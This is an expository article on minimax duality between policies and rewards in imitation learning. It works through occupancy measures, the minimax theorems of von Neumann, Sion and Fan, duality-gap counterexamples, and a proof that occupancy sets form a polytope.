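# Minimax duality between policies and rewards, and the convexity of occupancy-measure sets

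## What does it mean to swap min and max, and why would a learner want to?

In a two-player game where one player tries to lower a number and the other tries to raise it, minimax duality holds when the outcome does not depend on who commits first. Many machine learning methods set up such a game between a learner, who picks a policy (a rule for acting), and an adversary, who picks a reward function (a rule for scoring actions). The learner wants a policy that does well under every reward the adversary might pick, but it is often easier to fix a reward and then find the best policy for it. Swapping min and max means replacing one of these problems with the other. Whether the swap is valid depends largely on convexity. A set is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points.

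### Markov decision processes

The Markov decision process is the standard model of acting over time under uncertainty. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability distribution over starting states, transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ for moving to state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. At each step, an agent observes the state, takes an action, collects the reward and moves to a next state drawn from the transition probabilities. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

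A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always takes the same action in a given state, while a randomised one may spread its probability over several. Policies can also vary with the time step or depend on the whole history. The lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) distinguish these classes, which matters because the answer to a game can depend on which classes the learner may use.

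The value of a policy is the total reward it collects on average. With an infinite horizon, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards so that the sum stays finite:

$$J(\pi, r) = \mathbb{E}^{\pi}\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\Big).$$

With a finite horizon, the sum stops after a fixed number of steps and needs no discount. The policy usually varies from step to step.

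One of Grand-Clément's examples, slightly simplified, has three states: a start, a good state and a bad state. From the start, one action leads to the good state and the other to the bad one, and both states lead back to the start. The reward is 1 in the good state and 0 in the others. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a policy that chooses the good state with probability $q$ has value $q(1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + \dots) = 2q/3$.

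### Occupancy measures

The same value comes out of a different kind of bookkeeping, which records where the agent spends its time and leaves the rewards for afterwards. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted amount of time it spends on each state-action pair:

$$\mu^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

In the three-state example the start state has total occupancy $4/3$, the good state $2q/3$ and the bad state $2(1-q)/3$. These add up to 2, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the total discounted time available. Value is then occupancy times reward, summed over all pairs:

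$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

For a finite horizon, *On Imitation in Mean-Field Games* (Ramponi, He and colleagues, 2023) uses one state-action distribution per time step and also sums over the steps.

This change of variables makes value linear. Suppose an agent must make the right choice twice in a row to earn a reward of 1, and makes it with probability $x$ in the first state and $y$ in the second. Ignoring discounting, the value is $xy$. The policies $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are both worth 0, but the policy halfway between them, $(1/2, 1/2)$, is worth $1/4$. That policy is also halfway between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, whose average value is $1/2$, so here the midpoint is worth less than the average of the ends. Value is therefore neither convex nor concave in the action probabilities. *Convergence of a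 model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* (2024) also identifies this difficulty in games between a policy and a reward. Value is linear in the occupancy measure, and it is linear in the reward too. The remaining question is the shape of the set of occupancy measures that the allowed policies can produce. For the full class of policies, this set is a polytope, a bounded region with flat faces.

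### The imitation game

So far the reward has been given as part of the problem, but in practice it is often the hardest part to write down. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, observe that designers frequently tweak reward functions until the behaviour looks right, and that the behaviour is quite sensitive to how the reward is specified. In imitation learning, an expert with policy $\pi_E$ demonstrates the task instead, and the learner tries to do as well as the expert under a reward it never sees.

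The quantity the learner cares about is the expert's value minus its own, which Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call the imitation gap. The learner cannot compute it without the reward. What it can do is guard against the worst reward in some class $\mathcal{R}$ that it believes to contain the true one. Swamy (2021), in *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, gives a plain reason for this caution: someone who does not know which measure of difference from the expert is the right one can minimise the worst of them. That produces the imitation game, with payoff

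$$F(\pi, r) = J(\pi_E, r) - J(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu^{\pi_E}(s,a) - \mu^{\pi}(s,a)\big)\, r(s,a).$$

The learner picks $\pi$ to minimise $F$ and the adversary picks $r$ to maximise it. A positive payoff means the learner does worse than the expert. *EvIL* (2024), an imitation learning paper, states the game in this form, with rewards between −1 and 1.

Sign conventions vary across the literature, so the safe way to compare two papers is to check which player commits first. In robust decision problems, the subject of Grand-Clément's notes, the learner maximises its return and the adversary minimises it. Syed and Schapire also let the learner maximise, with its own value minus the expert's as the payoff. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) use the name "Min-Max-IRL" for a problem in which the reward player minimises and commits first.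 With the payoff $F$ above, that is a max-min problem, because changing the sign of a payoff exchanges min and max.

When the adversary may choose any reward between −1 and 1, its best reply to the learner's policy is to put +1 on every state-action pair where the expert spends more time than the learner and −1 wherever the expert spends less. The payoff is then the sum of the absolute differences between the two occupancy measures. A learner that commits first therefore looks for the policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's.

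### The advantage of moving second

The min-max value of the game is the result when the learner commits first and the adversary replies, $\min_{\pi} \max_{r} F(\pi, r)$. The max-min value is the result when the adversary commits first and the learner replies, $\max_{r} \min_{\pi} F(\pi, r)$. (Where a best choice does not exist, infimum and supremum take the place of min and max.) One inequality between them always holds:

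$$\max_{r} \min_{\pi} F(\pi, r) \;\le\; \min_{\pi} \max_{r} F(\pi, r).$$

The proof is short, and Rosenberg, in *Extreme Abridgement of Boyd and Vandenberghe's Convex Optimization*, gives it in two lines. Take any policy $\pi_0$ and any reward $r_0$. The smallest payoff available against $r_0$ is at most $F(\pi_0, r_0)$, and the largest payoff available against $\pi_0$ is at least $F(\pi_0, r_0)$, so

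$$\min_{\pi} F(\pi, r_0) \;\le\; F(\pi_0, r_0) \;\le\; \max_{r} F(\pi_0, r).$$

The left end does not depend on $\pi_0$ and the right end does not depend on $r_0$, so the inequality between them still holds when we choose $r_0$ to maximize the left end and $\pi_0$ to minimize the right end. The argument does not use convexity, linearity or any other property of $F$.

Moving second never hurts, because the second player knows what it is replying to. Rock-paper-scissors, which Kroer (2024) uses to introduce equilibrium in *AI, Games, and Markets*, is the extreme case. A player who must announce a single move first always loses. If a win for the maximising player counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the min-max value over single moves is 1 and the max-min value is −1. The difference between the two values, here 2, is the duality gap. If the players may commit to probabilities, each can announce that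 it will play every move with probability one third, and the announcement does not hurt it. Both values are then 0, and the pair of strategies is a saddle point, meaning that neither player gains by deviating alone.

### One state, two actions

The same thing happens in an imitation game small enough to solve by hand. It has one state, one step and two actions, $a$ and $b$, and the expert plays each half the time. Swamy mentions driving data of roughly this kind, where half the demonstrations swerve left around a tree and half swerve right. The adversary picks rewards $r_a$ and $r_b$ between −1 and 1, so the expert's value is their average, $(r_a + r_b)/2$.

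Suppose first that the learner may use only deterministic policies. If it commits to $a$, the payoff is

$$\frac{r_a + r_b}{2} - r_a = \frac{r_b - r_a}{2},$$

and the adversary replies with $r_a = -1$ and $r_b = 1$, which makes the payoff 1. Committing to $b$ fares no better, by symmetry. The min-max value is 1.

If the adversary commits first, the learner takes the action with the higher reward. The payoff is then $-|r_a - r_b|/2$, which is never positive, so the adversary does best by setting the two rewards equal, which makes the payoff 0. The max-min value is therefore 0, so the duality gap is 1.

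Now let the learner play $a$ with probability $p$. The payoff is $(1/2 - p)(r_a - r_b)$, which is $|1 - 2p|$ under the worst reward. The learner therefore chooses $p = 1/2$, matching the expert, and the min-max value, where the policy is chosen first, drops to 0. The max-min value was already 0 and stays there, because randomising doesn't help the learner when the reward is fixed, so the two values are now equal.

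The two versions differ in the order of "for every" and "there is". In any finite discounted Markov decision process, for every reward there is a deterministic policy at least as good as the expert, because there is always a deterministic optimal policy. But in the example, no single deterministic policy is at least as good as the expert for every reward. Someone who solved only the reward-first problem would get a value of 0 and might wrongly conclude that deterministic policies were enough.

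Arbital's AI alignment article *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* makes a looser claim, that either side in a two-player game may go first without changing the game's essential character. It proposes that a system that judges imitations could therefore fix its model before the human gives a demonstration. This is attractive because the human could inspect one concrete model instead of considering everything the system could have learned. In the supporting argument, however, the imitator can mix its strategies. Without mixing, the order can matter a good deal, as the one-state game shows.

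### What each order gives the learner

A learner that commits first to a policy attaining the min-max value $v$ is guaranteed to fall short of the expert by at most $v$, whichever reward in $\mathcal{R}$ is the true one. If the learner can use the expert's own policy, $v$ is at most 0, because copying the expert makes the payoff 0 under every reward.

A real learner has only a finite number of demonstrations, so it plays against an estimate of the expert's occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour bound the resulting error. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in the estimate of the expert's value over all rewards in the class. The learner picks the policy with the smallest worst-case gap to the estimated expert. The true expert's policy is one of the candidates, and its gap is at most $\Delta$, so the chosen policy's gap is also at most $\Delta$. Replacing the estimated expert with the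 true one adds at most another $\Delta$, so the chosen policy's worst-case gap to the true expert is at most $2\Delta$. For rewards that are bounded linear combinations of known features, $\Delta$ shrinks roughly like one over the square root of the number of demonstrations.

Committing to a reward first is inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* traces to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000, infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In the game, the adversary looks for the reward under which the expert compares best with the strongest competing policy. The learner then faces a standard problem with a known reward, for which many algorithms exist. *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm* points out that the reward is also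 easier to interpret than a policy and may be used to train new policies in a different environment.

Choosing the reward first also makes some facts easy to prove. Syed and Schapire want to show that one policy can match the expert under every reward they allow. They swap the order so that the reward is fixed first, and the best policy for that reward then does at least as well as the expert under it. Applying this result to the original order requires the two orders to have equal values. Syed and Schapire ensure this by letting the learner pick a deterministic policy at random at the start and follow it throughout.

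Even when the two orders give equal values, a policy found in the reward-first order may not be good. In the randomised one-state game, the adversary's best first move is to set the two rewards equal. Every policy is then optimal, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm might return "always play $a$", whose worst-case gap is 1. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour avoid such ties by adding a bonus for randomness to the learner's objective, which makes the best reply unique. With equal rewards in this game, that reply is to play each action half the time, as the expert does.

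The learner wants the guarantee that comes with choosing a policy first, but often has better tools for the problem in which the reward comes first. If it infers a reward from the expert and then optimises a policy for that reward, does it get the same result as preparing for every reward from the start?

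## Which theorems guarantee that the swap is valid?

A minimax theorem gives conditions under which a game has the same value whichever player chooses first. The learner picks $x$ from a set $X$ to minimize the payoff $f(x,y)$, and the adversary picks $y$ from a set $Y$ to maximize it. In the imitation game, $x$ is a policy or its occupancy measure and $y$ is a reward.

### Von Neumann's theorem

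The oldest such theorem comes from von Neumann (1928), in *Zur Theorie der Gesellschaftsspiele*, a paper on games of strategy. Each of two players has finitely many options and chooses a probability for each. If $g(i,j)$ is the payoff when the learner plays option $i$ and the adversary plays option $j$, the expected payoff is

$$f(x,y) = \sum_{i,j} x_i \, g(i,j) \, y_j.$$

This function is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each player's choice when the other's stays fixed. Von Neumann proved that

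$$\max_{y} \min_{x} f(x,y) = \min_{x} \max_{y} f(x,y).$$

In *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, Kjeldsen (2001) went through von Neumann's 1928 proof step by step and found that it covers more than the bilinear case, applying to a wider class of continuous payoffs, including non-linear ones. Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, suggest that most authors mention only the bilinear case because von Neumann's later book with Oskar Morgenstern did the same.

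For occupancy measures, it helps to allow sets other than lists of probabilities. *A very complicated proof of the minimax theorem* (Borwein, 2014) states the bilinear theorem for any two compact convex sets in Euclidean space, where compact means closed and bounded. The theorem also has a short proof, which uses the separating hyperplane theorem: if two convex sets do not overlap, some hyperplane has one set on each side.

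Let $V$ be the min-max value and take any number $c$ below it. Whatever $x$ the learner commits to, the adversary has a reply that pays more than $c$. Because $X$ is compact and $f$ is continuous, the adversary needs only finitely many replies $y_1, \dots, y_n$ for this. (For each $y$, the points $x$ with $f(x,y) \le c$ form a closed set. These sets have no point in common, and in a compact space some finite number of them must already have no point in common.)

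Now describe each $x$ by its list of payoffs $(f(x,y_1), \dots, f(x,y_n))$. Since $X$ is convex and $f$ is linear in $x$, these lists form a convex set in $n$-dimensional space. The lists with every entry at most $c$ form another convex set, and the two do not overlap. A separating hyperplane therefore gives weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_j w_j q_j \;\le\; \sum_j w_j f(x, y_j)$$

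for every $x$ in $X$ and every list $q$ with entries at most $c$. No weight can be negative, because the left side would then grow without limit as the matching entry of $q$ fell. Rescale the weights to add up to 1 and set every entry of $q$ to $c$. The weighted average of the payoffs is then at least $c$ for every $x$.

Let $\bar{y} = \sum_j w_j y_j$. This point is in $Y$ because $Y$ is convex, and $f(x, \bar{y})$ equals the weighted average $\sum_j w_j f(x, y_j)$ because $f$ is linear in $y$. An adversary that commits to $\bar{y}$ therefore gets at least $c$ against every $x$. This holds for every $c$ below $V$, so the max-min value is at least $V$, and it can never exceed $V$.

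The one-state game with two actions shows how the argument fails without convexity. Suppose the adversary's two replies are the rewards $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. The deterministic policies "always $a$" and "always $b$" have payoff lists $(-1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$. With $c = 1/2$, neither list has all its entries at most $c$, but their midpoint $(0,0)$ does, so no line can separate these two lists from the set of lists whose entries are all at most $c$.

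The last step also requires the adversary's set to be convex. Suppose the learner may randomise but the adversary may use only those two rewards. If the learner commits first, it can play each action half the time, which makes the payoff 0. If the adversary commits first, the learner always plays the better action and the payoff is −1. The average of the two rewards, $(0,0)$, would have kept the payoff at 0, but it is not in the adversary's set.

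### Weaker conditions: Sion and Fan

Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, replaced linearity with a condition on level sets. A function is quasi-convex if, for every number $c$, the points where it is at most $c$ form a convex set. It is quasi-concave if the same is true of the points where it is at least $c$. Every convex function is quasi-convex, and so is every increasing function of one variable, even if it is not convex.

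Sion's theorem gives equal values, with infimum and supremum in place of min and max where necessary, under these conditions:

- $X$ and $Y$ are convex, and at least one of them is compact.
- $f$ is quasi-convex and lower semicontinuous in $x$. Lower semicontinuous means that the points where $f$ is at most $c$ form a closed set, so that at a jump the function takes the lower value.
- $f$ is quasi-concave and upper semicontinuous in $y$, which is the mirror image.

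The hyperplane argument fails here because the payoff lists need not form a convex set. Sion instead used a theorem about covering a simplex with closed sets.

Sion's theorem generally can't be applied to policies directly, without occupancy measures, because the payoff may not be quasi-convex in the policy. For the agent that must make the right choice twice in a row, with probabilities $p$ and $q$, a reward of 1 makes the payoff $-pq$, which is quasi-convex on $[0,1]^2$. But if the adversary may also choose a reward of −1, the payoff becomes $pq$. This is 0 at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and positive halfway between them, so the policies with payoff at most 0 do not form a convex set.

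A different generalisation suits policies better. Fan, in *Minimax Theorems*, a report from December 1952, dropped the requirement that the players choose from sets in which averages make sense. The payoff is convex-like in $x$ if, for any two choices $x_1$ and $x_2$ and any weight $t$ between 0 and 1, there is a single choice $x_0$ with

$$f(x_0, y) \;\le\; t f(x_1, y) + (1-t) f(x_2, y) \quad \text{for every } y.$$

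The choice $x_0$ only has to do at least as well as the average of their payoffs for $x_1$ and $x_2$, whatever the adversary does, and it doesn't have to lie between them. In game terms, Frenk and colleagues say that for every mixed strategy, some pure strategy dominates it. Fan proved that the values are equal if $X$ is compact, $f$ is lower semicontinuous in $x$, and $f$ is convex-like in $x$ and concave-like in $y$. The set $Y$ needs no structure. The proof above still works with small changes. In the second step, adding every list that is at least as large as some payoff list makes the set convex again.

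In the imitation game, Fan's condition requires that, for any two policies, some policy does at least as well as a coin flip between them under every reward in the class. Suppose the class contains a small reward on each state-action pair and, for every reward, its negative. The new policy can't do better than the coin flip under $r$ without doing worse under $-r$, so the two have equal value under every reward. The new policy's occupancy measure is therefore the average of the original two policies' measures. For such a reward class, the payoff is convex-like in the policy if and only if the occupancy set is convex.

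Fan also found a necessary and sufficient condition for the two values to be equal when both sets are compact and the payoff is semicontinuous in the right directions. For any finite lists $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and $y_1, \dots, y_m$, there must be choices $x_0$ and $y_0$ such that $f(x_0, y_k) \le f(x_i, y_0)$ for all $i$ and $k$. This condition is harder to check than convexity, but it shows that convexity is not necessary.

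### What goes wrong without compactness or continuity

The swap can fail when neither player's set of strategies is compact. In an example that *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) traces to Abraham Wald, two players each name a positive integer, and the larger one wins. Even if the player who commits first randomises, the other can name a number large enough to win with probability as close to 1 as desired. If a win for the maximiser counts as 1 and a loss as −1, the value of the game is therefore 1 when the minimiser commits first and −1 when the maximiser does. The sets of mixed strategies are convex and the expected payoff is bilinear, but neither set is compact. Compactness of one set would be enough, and Wald proved that a game has a value if just one player is limited to finitely many options.

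An equally simple example by Sion shows that the swap can fail when a continuity condition is missing. Both players choose a number between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if the minimiser picks 0 and the maximiser picks a number below $1/2$, or if the minimiser picks 1 and the maximiser picks $1/2$ or more. Otherwise it is 1. If the minimiser moves second, they can always make the payoff 0 by replying with 0 or 1. If they move first, the maximiser can always reply to make it 1. Only one of Sion's conditions fails. When the minimiser picks 1, the payoff takes the lower value at its jump, but the condition requires the higher one.

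Randomising would give that game a value, but it does not always help. The game that Sion published with Philip Wolfe in 1957 has no value even in mixed strategies. The maximiser picks $u$ and the minimiser picks $v$, both between 0 and 1, with payoff

$$K(u,v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v < u \text{ or } v > u + \tfrac12, \\ 0 & \text{if } v = u \text{ or } v = u + \tfrac12, \\ -1 & \text{if } u < v < u + \tfrac12. \end{cases}$$

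A maximiser who commits first does best by playing $0$, $1/2$ and $1$ with probability $1/3$ each. This yields at least $1/3$ against every $v$. For example, against any $v$ strictly between $0$ and $1/2$, the three payoffs are $-1$, $1$ and $1$. A minimiser who commits first does best by playing $1/4$, $1/2$ and $1$ with probabilities $1/7$, $2/7$ and $4/7$, which holds the payoff to at most $3/7$. The duality gap is therefore $3/7 - 1/3 = 2/21$.

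Aspect and Ewerhart explain the gap as a contest to bid as close as possible to $1/2$ while staying below it. There is no closest number, so the player who moves second can always get a little nearer. Even a slight shift in the second line of jumps, from $v = u + 1/2$ to $v = u + \alpha$, removes the gap. The game then has a value of $1/3$ for every $\alpha$ between $1/2$ and 1, and a value of $1/2$ for every $\alpha$ between $1/3$ and $1/2$.

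Von Neumann's theorem guarantees a value when the interval is replaced with a finite grid, but that value is not very informative. It is $2/5$ for any even number of grid steps from four up. For an odd number it is $1/3$, $2/5$, $3/7$ or $1/2$, depending on how the payoff near the second line carries over to the grid, and $1/2$ is outside the range between the infinite game's two values. Someone who solved the discretised game on a computer would see no sign of the gap between those two values.

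*A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem* (Glicksberg, 1952) extends the minimax theorem to games with a continuous payoff, so the swap is valid when the players choose from compact sets and may randomise. In a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the imitation payoff is continuous because it is a finite sum of occupancies times rewards. If the rewards are bounded and the occupancy set is closed, convexity is the only remaining condition.

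### The gap as a difference of two distances

For the imitation game it is possible to say exactly how much is lost when the occupancy set is not convex. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be the occupancy set, which we take to be closed and bounded, and let $\operatorname{conv} \mathcal{M}$ be its convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of its points. Let the adversary's rewards be the unit ball of some norm, $\mathcal{R} = \{r : \|r\| \le 1\}$. The dual norm measures a difference between occupancy measures by the largest difference in value that an allowed reward can produce:

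$$\|\nu\|_* = \max_{\|r\| \le 1} \sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

With rewards between −1 and 1, this is the sum of absolute differences, as before.

A learner that commits first again looks for the closest occupancy measure, so the min-max value is the distance from the expert's measure to the occupancy set:

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{r} F(\pi, r) = \min_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \|\mu^{\pi_E} - \mu\|_*.$$

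If the adversary commits first, the learner minimises a linear function of $\mu$ over $\mathcal{M}$. Allowing it to use all of $\operatorname{conv} \mathcal{M}$ would change nothing, because a weighted average of several payoffs is never lower than the lowest of them. So the max-min value is the same for $\mathcal{M}$ and for its hull. But the hull is convex and compact, the reward ball is too, and the payoff is bilinear, so on the hull we may swap the order:

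$$\max_{r} \min_{\pi} F(\pi, r) = \max_{r} \min_{\mu \in \operatorname{conv} \mathcal{M}} \sum_{s,a} \big(\mu^{\pi_E} - \mu\big)\, r = \min_{\mu \in \operatorname{conv} \mathcal{M}} \|\mu^{\pi_E} - \mu\|_*.$$

The max-min value is the distance from the expert's measure to the convex hull. The duality gap is the first distance minus the second.

The same step appears in other fields. *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* (2026) uses Sion's theorem to show that the dual value of a budgeted bidding problem equals the value of a relaxed problem where the bidder may choose from the convex hull in every round. The gap in that problem is at most the largest reward available in one round, however many rounds there are, because some optimal relaxed solution needs averaging in at most one round. *Dueling Algorithms* (2011) also replaces each player's set of points with its hull. A player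 can reach any point of the hull on average by randomising, and linear programming then solves the game. In imitation learning, a learner who may draw one policy at random and keep it therefore has a min-max value equal to the distance to the hull, which is why Syed and Schapire's device closes the gap.

### Convexity is sufficient but not necessary

An example with one state, one step and three actions $a$, $b$ and $c$, with rewards between −1 and 1, illustrates both distances. The expert can use all three actions, but the learner cannot perform $c$ and must be deterministic. The learner's occupancy set has two points, "always $a$" and "always $b$", and its hull is the segment between them.

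| Expert's probabilities for $a$, $b$, $c$ | Min-max value | Max-min value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1, 0, 0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |
| $1/2, 1/2, 0$ | $1$ | $0$ | $1$ |
| $1/3, 1/3, 1/3$ | $4/3$ | $2/3$ | $2/3$ |
| $2/3, 0, 1/3$ | $2/3$ | $2/3$ | $0$ |

The occupancy set is equally non-convex in every row, but the gap is zero in two of them. In the last row, the learner cannot match the expert, but "always $a$" is as close to the expert as any point of the hull, so the gap is still zero. A non-convex set causes a gap only when some average of its points is strictly closer to the expert than every point in the set.

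The largest possible gap is a known measure of non-convexity. *Asymptotically Strong Dual of Smooth Nonconvex Problems* (2026) uses the greatest distance from any point of the hull to the set. By the triangle inequality, the gap in the imitation game is at most this distance, measured in the dual norm. The gap equals this distance when the expert is at the point of the hull farthest from the set. The swap is therefore valid for every expert measure exactly when the occupancy set is convex, though it may be valid for a particular expert even when the set is not convex.

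### When the expert's data can open a gap

If one of the learner's allowed policies produces the expert's measure, that measure is in $\mathcal{M}$, so both distances are zero whatever the shape of the set. For single-agent imitation, Ramponi and colleagues equate the smallest total distance to the expert with a max-min over bounded rewards. When the learner can use the expert's own policy, this equality holds without a minimax theorem because both sides are zero.

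If transitions are random, the frequencies in a finite sample of demonstrations usually don't match any policy. Let $\Delta$ be the estimation error from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound. If the true expert is attainable, the estimated measure is still within $\Delta$ of the occupancy set, so the gap is at most $\Delta$.

Pooled data are more troublesome. Suppose one driver always swerves left around the tree and another always swerves right. A deterministic learner could copy either driver perfectly, but their combined demonstrations are half left and half right, as in the second row of the table, and the gap is 1. More data from the same two drivers doesn't reduce it. An expert with abilities that the learner lacks can also cause a lasting gap, as the third row shows.

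Regularisation can open a gap even when the expert is attainable and the occupancy set is convex. Return to the one-state game with two actions, and let the learner play $a$ with any probability $p$. The expert plays each action half the time. Now charge the learner for being unpredictable, with a penalty of $2k \min(p, 1-p)$ for some $k > 0$. A learner that commits first faces

$$|1 - 2p| + 2k \min(p, 1-p),$$

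which has a minimum of 1 or $k$, whichever is smaller. If the reward comes first, the learner can always pick a deterministic policy, pay no penalty and do at least as well as the expert, so the max-min value is 0. A high cost of randomising has the same effect as a ban.

This penalty causes a gap because it is not convex. In the reward-first order, the learner does as well as if the penalty were replaced by the largest convex function below it, which here is zero. *Refined Shapley-Folkman Lemma and Its Application in Duality Gap Estimation* (2016) describes a similar relationship in constrained optimisation. If $v(z)$ is the best value after shifting the constraints by $z$, the original problem's value is $v(0)$, while the dual problem's value is that of a convexified version of $v$ at 0. A penalty that is convex in the occupancy measure causes no gap on a convex set.

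### Equal values, saddle points and the learner's policy

When people say that a game "has a solution", they often don't distinguish between equal values and a saddle point. A saddle point implies equal values, as Kjeldsen shows in following von Neumann's proof. Equal values imply a saddle point only if each player also has a best first move. Suppose the learner picks a point $(x_1, x_2)$ in the disc of radius 1 around $(0,1)$ to minimize the payoff $x_1 + y x_2$, and the adversary picks any number $y \ge 0$ to maximize it. The learner's best first move is $(0,0)$, which makes the payoff 0 for every $y$. If the adversary moves first, the learner can reduce the payoff to $y - \sqrt{1 + y^2}$, which approaches 0 as $y$ grows but never reaches it. The values are equal, but there is no saddle point because the adversary has no best $y$.

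Equal values imply approximate saddle points. Aspect and Ewerhart cite a result that a two-person zero-sum game has a value exactly when, for every $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating. In the imitation game with a compact occupancy set and a norm ball of rewards, each player has an optimal choice when moving first, so equal values guarantee an exact saddle point.

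Neither property removes the problem of ties, which can arise even when the adversary has only one optimal reward. Suppose the expert plays $a$, $b$ and $c$ with probability $1/3$ each, and the learner can randomise between $a$ and $b$. Both values are now $2/3$, and a saddle point exists. The adversary's only optimal reward is 1 for $c$ and −1 for the other two actions, and every policy available to the learner does equally well under it. However, playing $a$ and $b$ half the time each has a worst-case gap of $2/3$, the lowest possible, while always playing $a$ has a worst-case gap of $4/3$. The saddle-point policy is always among the best replies to the optimal reward, and a strictly convex objective for the learner would make it the only one.

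## Why do the occupancy measures of all policies form a polytope?

An agent can spend time in a state only if it starts or arrives there. This gives one linear equation for each state, and the occupancy set consists of all nonnegative solutions to these equations. Sets defined by linear equations and inequalities are convex, so min and max are interchangeable when the learner may use every policy and the class of rewards is convex.

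### The flow constraints

Let $p_0(s)$ be the probability of starting in state $s$, and let $\mu(s) = \sum_a \mu(s,a)$ be the total discounted time in $s$. For any policy $\pi$, separating the first step from the later ones gives

$$\mu^{\pi}(s') = p_0(s') + \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t+1} \Pr{}^{\pi}(s_{t+1} = s').$$

An agent that is in $s'$ at time $t+1$ was in some state $s$ at time $t$, took some action $a$ and moved to $s'$. The probability on the right is therefore the sum of $\Pr^{\pi}(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, P(s' \mid s,a)$ over all pairs. Substituting this and collecting the discounted terms gives

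$$\mu(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s', \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0.$$

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) calls these the Bellman flow constraints. In the earlier three-state example with $\gamma = 1/2$, the good and bad states have total occupancy $2/3$ and both lead back to the start. By these constraints, the start state's occupancy should be $1 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac23 = 4/3$, which matches the direct count.

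The derivation uses the Markov property of the transitions but no assumption about how the policy chooses its actions, so the constraints also hold for policies that depend on the whole history. Adding the equations over all states gives $T = 1 + \gamma T$ for the total occupancy $T$, so $T = 1/(1-\gamma)$. The set of solutions is therefore bounded, which makes it a polytope.

### From a measure back to a policy

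So far this shows only that the occupancy set lies inside the polytope. To show that it fills the polytope, take any solution $\mu$ of the flow constraints and normalise over actions:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\mu(s)} \quad \text{if } \mu(s) > 0,$$

with any choice of actions where $\mu(s) = 0$. Let $P_{\pi}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) P(s' \mid s,a)$ be the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under this policy. Since $\mu(s,a) = \mu(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, the flow constraints become

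$$\mu(s') = p_0(s') + \gamma \sum_s P_{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, \mu(s).$$

The true state occupancies of $\pi$ satisfy the same equations, so we only need to show that the solution is unique. If there were two solutions, their difference $d$ would satisfy $d(s') = \gamma \sum_s P_{\pi}(s' \mid s)\, d(s)$. Taking absolute values and summing over $s'$ gives $\sum_s |d(s)| \le \gamma \sum_s |d(s)|$. Since $\gamma < 1$, $d$ must be $0$. The policy $\pi$ therefore produces the measure $\mu$. Syed and colleagues prove uniqueness with a matrix argument.

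Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, state that $\pi$ is the only stationary policy with occupancy measure $\mu$. This is true if the agent visits every state. At a state the agent never reaches, the policy can choose any action without changing the measure. Grand-Clément and Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, give all actions equal probability at such states. The choice there does not affect the imitation payoff, but two learners with identical occupancy measures may behave very differently if something pushes them into a state that neither would normally visit.

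The occupancy measure of any policy with memory satisfies the flow constraints, so normalising it gives a stationary policy with the same occupancies. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum called this result well known in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* (2008), citing a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. But Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman wrote in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) that they knew of no formal proof of it for finite problems.

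Laroche and colleagues give an example with a single state and two actions, one that continues the episode and one that ends it. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a policy that continues once and then stops has occupancies of 1 for continuing and $1/2$ for stopping. Dividing these by their sum gives the action probabilities of a memoryless policy, which continues with probability $2/3$ at every step. Its occupancy for continuing is $(2/3)/(1 - 1/3) = 1$, the same as the original policy's. The original policy always takes exactly two actions, while the memoryless one may stop immediately or go on for a long time. The two policies have equal value for every reward on state-action pairs, but a reward for finishing in exactly two steps would distinguish them.

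### Finite horizons

With $H$ steps and no discounting, there is one distribution $\mu_h(s,a)$ for each step $h$, and the constraints link each step to the next:

$$\mu_1(s) = p_0(s), \qquad \mu_{h+1}(s') = \sum_{s,a} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \mu_h(s,a), \qquad \mu_h(s,a) \ge 0.$$

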